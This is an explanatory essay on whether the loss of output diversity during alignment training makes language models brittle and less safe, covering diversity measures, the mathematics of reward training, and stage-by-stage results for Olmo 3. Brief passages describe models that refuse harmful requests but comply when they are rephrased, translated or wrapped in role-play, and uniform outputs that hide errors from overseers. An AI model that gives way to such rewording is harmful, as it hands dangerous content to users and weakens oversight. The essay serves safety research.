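# Does the loss of output diversity in alignment training make language models brittle and less safe?

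## What output diversity, distribution shift and brittleness mean

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from those probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ. The training that turns a raw model into a useful and harmless assistant usually improves the answers but makes them more alike. Researchers call a large drop in output diversity "diversity collapse", "homogenisation" or "mode collapse". *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that "mode collapse" is also the name of a well-documented fault in generative adversarial networks, another kind of generative model.

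Much of the writing on this collapse concerns creative work and the range of opinions a model expresses. A more worrying hypothesis is that the collapse makes models less safe. A model with few ways of answering might fail when the requests it receives change, and its errors might be harder to notice when its answers are uniform. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) says that how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous "remains understudied". Part of the difficulty is that people use "diversity", "robustness" and "safety" for several different things.

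### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained on a large body of general text. It continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Alignment training consists of the training stages after pretraining.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. One form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those judgements to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Another form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. A more recent stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on tasks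 such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published weights and data, went through this sequence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe the making of its "Think" version: SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. An older recipe appears in Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, where RLHF follows SFT and the model maximises

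$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big).$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the answer and *RM* the reward model's score. The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those it had after SFT. β sets the weight of the penalty (0.05 in these experiments).

### Two places to look for variety

One can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers, or ask it many questions and compare across them. Kirk and colleagues give a formula for each. For each of *N* inputs they draw *K* answers from the model π, forming a set $O_i$, and they apply some measure of diversity *D*:

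$$\text{PerInput}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

$$\text{AcrossInput}_D(\pi) = D\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} O_i[1]\Big)$$

The symbol $O_i[1]$ stands for the first answer drawn for input *i*, so across-input diversity pools one answer per input. The experiments used *K* = 16 and *N* = 500, with sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would favour the most likely words, and a higher one would make the probabilities more even.

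A model that has memorised one good answer to every question has no per-input diversity but plenty of across-input diversity. A model that opens every reply with the same reassurance and closes it with the same offer of help loses some across-input diversity too. The distinction matters for safety because repeatedly sampling one request measures only per-input diversity, so detecting a habit that spreads over unrelated requests requires comparing replies to different inputs.

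### Four measures, and an example on which they disagree

Both formulas leave *D* open. The simplest choice counts distinct n-grams, an n-gram being a run of *n* consecutive words: divide the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Longer answers repeat more words, so this ratio falls with length even when nothing else changes. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows a roughly linear decline across several dialogue datasets and proposes a correction, which compares the count *U* of different n-grams with the number one would expect from *T* random draws out of a vocabulary of size *V*:

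$$EAD = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning rather than wording. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and places texts of similar meaning close together. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction.

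A third approach uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every pair of answers in both directions, score each contradiction +1, each neutral result 0 and each entailment −1, and add up the scores. Karouzos and colleagues use a rescaled version. They average the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction over pairs, then subtract the result from one. Answers that all entail one another score 0, unrelated answers score 1, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments.

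The Vendi score comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, who borrowed it from ecology, where biologists express diversity as an effective number of species. Put the similarities between *n* answers into an *n* × *n* matrix *S*, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of *S*/*n*. These are never negative and they sum to one, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. Then

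$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Five identical answers score 1, and five completely dissimilar answers score 5. A score of 2 means the answers have as much variety as two completely dissimilar answers.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) includes an example that shows why the choice of diversity measure matters. Crowdworkers wrote sets of five replies to someone who wants to know what they missed in the first twenty minutes. One set, reordered here, is: "It was pretty dull", "Very little, it was uneventful", "Not much", "Not anything that important", "Blah, you didn't miss anything". All five replies mean the same thing, but 16 of their 20 words are different, giving a distinct-word ratio of 0.80. A second set includes "Pretty much everything", its opposite "Nothing, really", and "Why do you even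 care?". Its ratio is 22 out of 25, or 0.88, so the two sets are nearly equally diverse in vocabulary even though the replies in the second differ much more in meaning.

The other measures need a trained model, so the lower rows of the table use idealised values. The similarity between any two replies is assumed to be 0.9 in the first set and 0.2 in the second. The replies in the first set are also assumed to all entail one another, and the second set is assumed to contain one contradictory pair and nine neutral pairs.

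| Measure | Same meaning, different words | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| NLI diversity (rescaled) | 0 | 1.1 |
| Vendi score | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Lexical diversity, variety in wording, hardly separates the sets. Semantic diversity, variety in what the answers mean, separates them at once.

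The pattern holds beyond one example. Tevet and Berant had workers write sets of replies with either high or low variety of content, while varying the wording in both. A good measure should rank the high-variety sets above the low-variety ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, distinct n-grams reached 0.34 and embedding distance 0.59 on the dialogue task. Stasaski and Hearst reached 0.62 with a version of their NLI score that weights each prediction by the classifier's confidence. Human raters reached 0.63. The confidence intervals of the best measures overlap, so none of the semantic measures is clearly best. When the sets came instead from a language model at different temperatures, the order reversed, with distinct n-grams at 0.89 and the weighted NLI score at 0.44. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mainly changes the form of a text rather than its content.

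The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions in real assistants. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the Think version, which on its own would look like a gain in diversity, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Semantic measures can also miss differences in diversity. If a model gives *m* unrelated kinds of answer equally often, the average distance between answers in a large sample is 1 − 1/*m*. This goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 as *m* goes from two to four to eight, so further variety barely changes it, while the Vendi score doubles each time. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into variety (how many kinds of item there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different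 the kinds are). It tests embedding-based measures on each component, and several alternatives beat average pairwise distance, the most common choice, on all three. The test sets held 10,000 items, far more than the sixteen answers of a typical model experiment, so the ranking may not carry over exactly, but the distinction between the components does. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request 98 times in 100 and complies twice has two kinds of answer in very poor balance, and a safety evaluator wants to find the rare kind.

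None of the four measures accounts for quality. A model that produced unrelated nonsense would score well on most of them. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality.

### Distribution shift, the generalisation gap and brittleness

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it later receives. It can be small, as when a user phrases a familiar request in an unusual way, or large. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from the web forum Reddit, then tested them on news articles. They tested instruction-following models first on requests like those in training, then on a mixed public collection, and then on requests with several dependent steps.

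The generalisation gap is performance on familiar inputs minus performance on shifted ones. It is tempting to read a small gap as good news, but the gap and the level of performance answer different questions. Take two invented models and the percentage of requests each handles well:

| | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 5 |

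Model A has the larger gap but still performs better on shifted inputs. A model that failed at everything would have a gap of zero. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues report both the gap and performance on shifted inputs. In their experiments, the training method with the smaller gap does not always perform better on those inputs.

Brittleness means a large loss of performance, or of safe behaviour, under a modest shift. Researchers usually measure safe behaviour by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If one model's rate rises from 1% to 9% when users wrap their requests in a role-play, and another's rises from 12% to 14%, the first model is more brittle but safer in both conditions. Narrow models may therefore be brittle without being less safe than varied ones, so an experimenter has to report the rate before the shift, the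 rate after it and the difference. Performance and safety also need separate tests. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that a change of input format can break a model's safe behaviour while leaving its task ability intact.

### Four things that "diversity" can name

Confusion about diversity is widespread. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that only about 60% of the papers it covered measured diversity. It recommends that researchers state why they want diversity, what should be diverse, at which stage, and how they will measure it. Questions about safety require distinguishing four meanings of diversity.

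Variety in training inputs is the range of requests in the training data. Training coverage is a similar concept. It is the share of the inputs and failures encountered in use that also appear in the training data. A very varied dataset can still miss the one kind of request that causes trouble. Su and colleagues cite work that links more diverse training corpora to better performance across tasks.

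Variety in training answers is separate from variety in requests. A developer could collect a million different requests and have one teacher model answer them all in the same way. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from two teacher models during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more sources where varied output is valuable.

In the hypothesis, "diversity" means variety in a model's outputs, which the formulas above measure. A user can change it after training without changing the data, for instance by raising the temperature.

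Variety across models is about whether models from separate developers give similar answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews evidence of convergence both within a model's repeated samples and between independently trained models. Either kind of convergence can occur without the other. For example, ten models might each repeat a single answer, but a different one for each model.

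Much of the argument over safety depends on switching between these meanings. Evidence that training on a wider range of requests makes a model less brittle is about inputs. It does not show that a less brittle model must also give varied answers, or that making a model's answers more varied would make it less brittle.

### What might go wrong

There are at least three ways in which narrow output could be a safety liability, and they call for different tests.

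The most direct safety failure is unsafe behaviour under distribution shift. For example, a model might refuse a request for a poison recipe in plain English but supply it when the request is in another language or inside a story. The answer itself is harmful, so the test is the rate of harmful responses to shifted requests.

Lower output diversity may also make errors harder to detect, even if it doesn't make them more frequent. An overseer who samples a model several times can treat disagreement among the answers as a warning, but there is no disagreement if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

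Correlated failure means that several samples, copies or models make the same error on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose three systems each err on 10% of inputs and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of inputs. If they always err together, it is wrong on 10%, which is no better than one system alone. Voting can even reduce accuracy on misleading questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote over sixteen samples was less accurate than a single answer for all the models they tested. This result shows how voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, but not that alignment training made the wrong answer most common, since voting also reduced the base model's accuracy.

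### The hypothesis, stated so that it can fail

Not every loss of variety is a concern. Dhingra points out that safety often requires a model to keep to its limits consistently, however a user phrases the request. In Dhingra's example, a good model answering a question about severe chronic pain consistently avoids dangerous dosages but varies the treatments it describes. The hypothesis is therefore about variety among acceptable answers, chiefly semantic variety, and it would make no sense to test it by counting occasional compliance with harmful requests as welcome diversity.

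With that restriction, it says:

> Alignment training reduces the diversity of a model's acceptable answers, and this loss itself makes safe behaviour more brittle, increases undetected errors, or makes failures more correlated.

The hypothesis is causal. A test would compare two models trained from the same base, with equal training coverage, skill and harmful-response rates on familiar requests, that differ only in how varied their acceptable answers are. The hypothesis predicts that the narrower model will do worse on at least one of the three liabilities. Two rival views predict otherwise. One is that narrowing is the purpose of safety training, so added variety gives no protection and may reopen routes to harmful responses that training had closed. The other is that something else, such as thin training coverage, causes both the narrowness and the brittleness, so increasing variety alone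 would not reduce the brittleness.

The hypothesis is false for a given liability if researchers raise semantic diversity, keep other conditions fixed, and find no improvement, with estimates precise enough to rule out an effect large enough to matter in practice. If safety declines, the effect is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. If safety improves only when the method for raising diversity also adds new kinds of training requests, the improvement comes from broader coverage of requests rather than output diversity.

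A correlation between output diversity and robustness among released models is weak evidence either way, because the models also differ in size, data and training method. A single model with uniform outputs that proved robust wouldn't refute the claim either, since lost diversity could make models more brittle while other factors outweigh the effect. The answer may also differ from one problem to another. For example, restoring variety could help an overseer catch mistakes without improving refusals in an unfamiliar language.

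## How alignment training narrows a model's outputs

Researchers at first blamed the loss of variety on RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave confident, repetitive answers where its base model gave varied ones. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to a comment on the correction, OpenAI later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have played a part, since those outputs came from earlier models and OpenAI did not specify how it had trained them. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*,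 a follow-up post from March 2023, reported that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than models trained with RLHF, and that some RLHF models gave more varied outputs than a base model. Both imitation and reward training can narrow a model's outputs, in different ways.

### The optimum of reward training

For RLHF, one can calculate what a perfectly trained model would do. Write *r*(*x*,*y*) for the reward model's score and $\pi_{ref}$ for the reference model, usually the model as it stands after SFT. For a given input *x*, the goal is to find the answer probabilities π that maximise

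$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Now take the candidate solution

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{ref}) + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in *J*, and the reference model cancels:

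$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so *J* is largest when π equals π\*. The best solution therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then rescales. For two answers, *Z* drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

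Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and β is 0.05, the value in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the optimum for several reward gaps and the chance that the lower-scoring answer appears at least once in sixteen samples.

| Reward gap | Odds at the optimum | Share of the higher-scoring answer | Chance of seeing the other in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | over 99.9% |
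| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.07% |

When the reward gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the weaker answer goes from common to practically absent. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that β is often as low as 0.001, where a gap of 0.1 gives odds above 10<sup>43</sup> to 1 in favour of the stronger answer. They conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, and that more computing power or better optimisation would not prevent it.

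*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It claims that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is too weak to be much use, because someone who samples a model sixteen times is unlikely to see an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

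*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, moves the optimum back towards the reference model and so ought to preserve more variety, although Kirk and colleagues did not find that it did in practice. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not necessarily help either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either direction can have a varied or a concentrated optimum, depending mostly on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities, even though textbooks call the usual direction "mode-seeking" and the opposite one "mass-covering".

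### Answers that are equally good

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct answer typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, so the exponential in the ratio formula is 1 for any two correct answers. If the reference model gives one correct solution nine times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation, in which training never raised the rarer solution's probability relative to the common one's.

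They count this as a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. However, the correct answers are as varied as they were in the reference model. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 1 cuts the odds of a wrong answer by a factor of about 485 million, so the variety that came from mistakes disappears. So if a model trained on verifiable rewards gives less varied *correct* answers than it did before, equal rewards and a KL penalty alone cannot explain it.

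When the reference model rarely gives the better answer, β determines which answer the trained model favours. In another simulation, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a second had a reward of 1, but the reference model gave the first about 6.7 times as often. Setting the ratio formula equal to one predicts that the trained model's preference will switch at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the model favoured the more common answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10. A low β can therefore help variety as well as harm it, because it can bring out good answers that the reference model rarely gives. It also exaggerates small differences in reward, which may be errors of the reward model.

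### From a slim majority to near-unanimity

The rewards in RLHF come from human judgements, and people disagree. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF can cause "preference collapse", where training virtually ignores minority preferences, even if the reward model represents those preferences perfectly.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the share *p* of raters who prefer one answer:

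$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where Δ is the reward of that answer minus the reward of the other.

Putting that difference into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.05, the exponent is 20. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability. If raters split 51 to 49 between them, the optimum splits about 69 to 31. If raters split 70 to 30, the odds become about 23 million to 1. Xiao and colleagues note that with no penalty, the optimum always produces the majority's choice, even if the majority is only 51%.

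The trained model reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1 and the reference model has no preference. If β is 1 but the reference model favours one answer by 9 to 1, and raters prefer the same answer by 51 to 49, the trained model favours it by about 9.4 to 1. Xiao and colleagues emphasise this inherited bias because the reference model has not yet been trained on human preferences. Stopping training early limits the effect but leaves the training target biased, so they propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety.

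Such sharpening is a fault on some questions but not on others, and the formula does not distinguish between them. On a matter of taste, a model that always gives the answer that 51% of people prefer misrepresents the other 49%. But if 70% of raters recognise the correct dosage of a medicine and 30% are mistaken, a developer wants the model to give the correct dosage almost every time.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

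Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. If raters carry this "typicality bias" into their judgements, the reward contains an extra term. The base model's log-probability can stand in for how typical a text is, which gives, leaving out noise,

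$$r(x,y)=r_{true}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{ref}(y|x),$$

where α measures the strength of the bias. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{true}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This breaks the tie between equally good answers. If two such answers again start at a ratio of 9 to 1, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 when α equals β (an exponent of 2) and 6,561 to 1 when α is three times β (an exponent of 4). When β is small, even a slight preference for ordinary answers is enough to make a rare but equally good answer much rarer.

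To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 when one base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another did. These values shouldn't be used in the example above, because they come from average log-probabilities per token and from a rating scale that may not match a reward model's. It is also unclear how much of the effect is bias, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer might well be more typical. The mechanism requires only that typical text earn higher ratings at equal correctness, which the data do support.

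### Few teachers, and the chat format

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs even without a reward. It trains the model to make the example answers as probable as possible, and the best way to do that is to reproduce their distribution. If the base model solves a type of problem in five ways but the teacher uses only one, a student that imitates the teacher perfectly will also use only one, no matter how many examples it sees. The model can lose good answers as well as bad ones, because the training treats a good answer that is missing from the examples the same as a bad one.

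A teacher model with narrow outputs can therefore make the models trained on them narrow too. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated commentary, claims that models trained on text from ChatGPT reproduce its uniformity even when their developers use no RLHF. It presents no measurements, but the claim fits the theory. Training on a teacher's outputs may also explain losses in across-input diversity. The reward optimum treats each input separately, whereas an opening that the teacher overuses can appear in its answers to every kind of request.

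Chat templates are another proposed cause. A template wraps a user's message in the role labels and special symbols used in training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with the full template and as plain instructions. Plain instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one set of story completions, the average embedding distance was 0.38 without the template and 0.20 with it. When asked for random news 1,024 times, the plain prompt produced headlines on subjects such as sport, health and politics, while the templated prompt produced mostly science headlines.

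They then tested which parts of the template mattered. Replacing its special symbols with meaningless ones made only a modest difference, and keeping just the words "user" and "assistant" still produced less varied answers than a bare instruction did. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the template seems to trigger habits that the model acquired in training. This makes it more a trigger for the effects of the other causes than a competing explanation. An evaluator who leaves out the template may therefore overstate the variety that users will encounter.

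### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage caused the loss of diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, researchers had blamed DPO for the loss in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks more broadly, and SFT in reasoning. The developers of Olmo 3 published a checkpoint from each stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could track the loss through three lines of training from one base model.

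The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. Including the base model, there are 13 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks in summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction-following, creative writing and contested values. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring, so the results concern final answers only.

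The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The largest drop in the table came from imitation, which uses no reward or KL penalty, so the reward optimum does not explain it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited range of answers from the Think line's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Imitation reduced diversity more on problems where one method of solution dominates. The model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 54% on harder geometry problems.

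The Instruct figure of 38% for SFT is the loss that remained after a partial recovery. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, when most of the variety had already gone. Fine-tuning on answers from a wider set of sources then recovered a median of 40% of the loss. This recovery is encouraging evidence for the teacher explanation, but a clean test would change only the number of teachers, and the Instruct data also dropped the reasoning traces and added new kinds of task.

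The Instruct line lost 23 points during DPO, while the Think line lost only 4. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has the strongest effect when the preferred and rejected answers differ clearly. After the Think line's SFT, both answers in a pair were close to the model's usual response, so DPO had little difference to amplify. The same method can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on the training before it, which may be why earlier studies blamed different stages.

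The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the formula for π\* does not describe it. This stage slightly widened the Think line's answers and narrowed the Instruct line's. On GSM8K, the Instruct line's loss at this stage equaled 37% of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity. They kept 99% on average when rewarded for following format instructions, and 88% with pass-or-fail rewards for code. But they also improved little, solving between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have kept so much diversity partly because the training changed them so little.

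Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was narrowing the answers. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but the answers stayed about as uniform as before, which rules out written reasoning as the source of most of the loss of diversity. This doesn't contradict Yun and colleagues, because the models still received their usual chat format.

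These results come from one family of fairly small models, and larger models may behave differently. The main comparison used a single sampling temperature, 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Using the same temperature for every model is fair in one sense, but the measured losses might be larger or smaller at a different temperature. None of the 15 tasks involves harmful requests, so the percentages apply to ordinary answers, not refusals.

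### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and that loss of diversity is harmless. To separate it from the loss that matters for the hypothesis, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity both among all sixteen answers ($D_a$) and among only the correct ones ($D_c$). The fall in $D_c$ divided by the fall in $D_a$ is the share of the lost diversity that is true narrowing rather than the removal of wrong answers.

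Suppose that training lowers overall diversity ($D_a$) from 0.30 to 0.10 and diversity among correct answers ($D_c$) from 0.15 to 0.07. These are drops of 0.20 and 0.08, so 40% of the collapse is true narrowing. The remaining 60% is the loss of variety that came from wrong answers.

| Task | Share of the fall that is true narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83.4% |
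| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

Whether alignment training removed mostly good variety or mostly mistakes depended on the task. On IFEval, most of the lost variety was among answers that satisfied the instructions, while on HumanEval, nearly all of it was among programs that did not work.

The base model's correct answers already varied little. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of its 16 answers were correct, and these had a Vendi score of 1.7. The final Think and Instruct models gave about 15 correct answers, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. A larger set of answers has more room for variety, so this comparison somewhat understates the narrowing, but the diversity of correct answers still fell much less than overall diversity.

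A figure like 83.4% also makes the split look more exact than it is. $D_c$ is only meaningful for prompts with at least two correct answers, so a weaker model's score can be based on easier prompts. The results also depend on the choice of measure, particularly for code. The HumanEval figure comes from embeddings designed for ordinary text. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' structure instead, they found that Think's correct solutions closely resembled one another.

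## The case that narrowing makes models brittle

On some tasks, alignment training removes correct answers along with mistakes. Ian Rios-Sialer, the independent researcher who wrote *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, regards this kind of loss as a safety problem. Rios-Sialer wants AI safety researchers to include homogenisation in their evaluations and threat models, which are accounts of how a system could cause harm.

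Rios-Sialer does not object to all narrowing. Driving toxic output to zero is "healthy mode collapse". The worry is "emergent homogenization", an unintended loss of variety that comes along with the intended one. Rios-Sialer argues that rare cases matter more than their frequency suggests, since edge cases decide whether autonomous vehicles are safe and rare behaviours can show how to adapt to new situations. These are arguments, not measurements, and they are very general. To conclude that a narrowed language model is brittle and unsafe, one needs four more specific claims:

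1. Alignment training removes acceptable ways of answering.
2. Under a distribution shift, some of the lost ways would have worked where the surviving one fails.
3. The model cannot recover them when it needs them.
4. The resulting failures include unsafe ones.

The Olmo 3 results support the first claim, though much more strongly for some tasks than for others. The other three claims are harder to establish.

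### Two strategies and a random failure

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by strategy A or strategy B, and both always work on familiar inputs. A shift in the inputs then disables either A or B with equal probability. A collapsed model always uses A. A varied model chooses afresh on each try, using A with probability *q*. Its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − *q*<sup>*k*</sup> if the shift disables A and 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup> if it disables B.

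| Share of tries using A | One try, average | One try, worst case | Four tries, average | Four tries, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 67% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% | 94% |

The average success rate on a single try is 50% for every mixture, so a benchmark that samples one answer per question would show no difference between these models. Variety helps in the worst case and when the model can retry. If the shift disables A, the collapsed model fails every time it tries, while the even mixture succeeds within four tries about 94% of the time.

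The example favors variety because it assumes the shift is equally likely to disable A or B. If the shift disables A only 10% of the time and B the other 90%, a model that always uses A succeeds on 90% of single tries, while the even mixture succeeds on 50%. With four tries, the mixture succeeds 94% of the time, slightly more than the 90% for always using A. Retries also help only if someone can tell which try worked. A programmer can run a test, but a patient who receives four different pieces of medical advice may have no way to pick the right one.

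### Why training might keep the fragile strategy

A developer who knew that A was fragile would train the model to use B, but tests on familiar inputs may not show that A is fragile. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one the developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

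Fifty copies of an image classifier, trained identically except for their random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean pictures did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones.

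D'Amour and colleagues got a similar result when they trained language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All the models agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but they differed much more in their reliance on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a model's associations of gender with occupations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

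The copies fail in different ways, which suggests that the training data allowed several strategies and that chance determined which one each copy learned. If the data had forced every copy into the same mistake, they would all fail in the same way. The variation supports the claim that there can be workable alternatives that ordinary testing does not distinguish from fragile ones.

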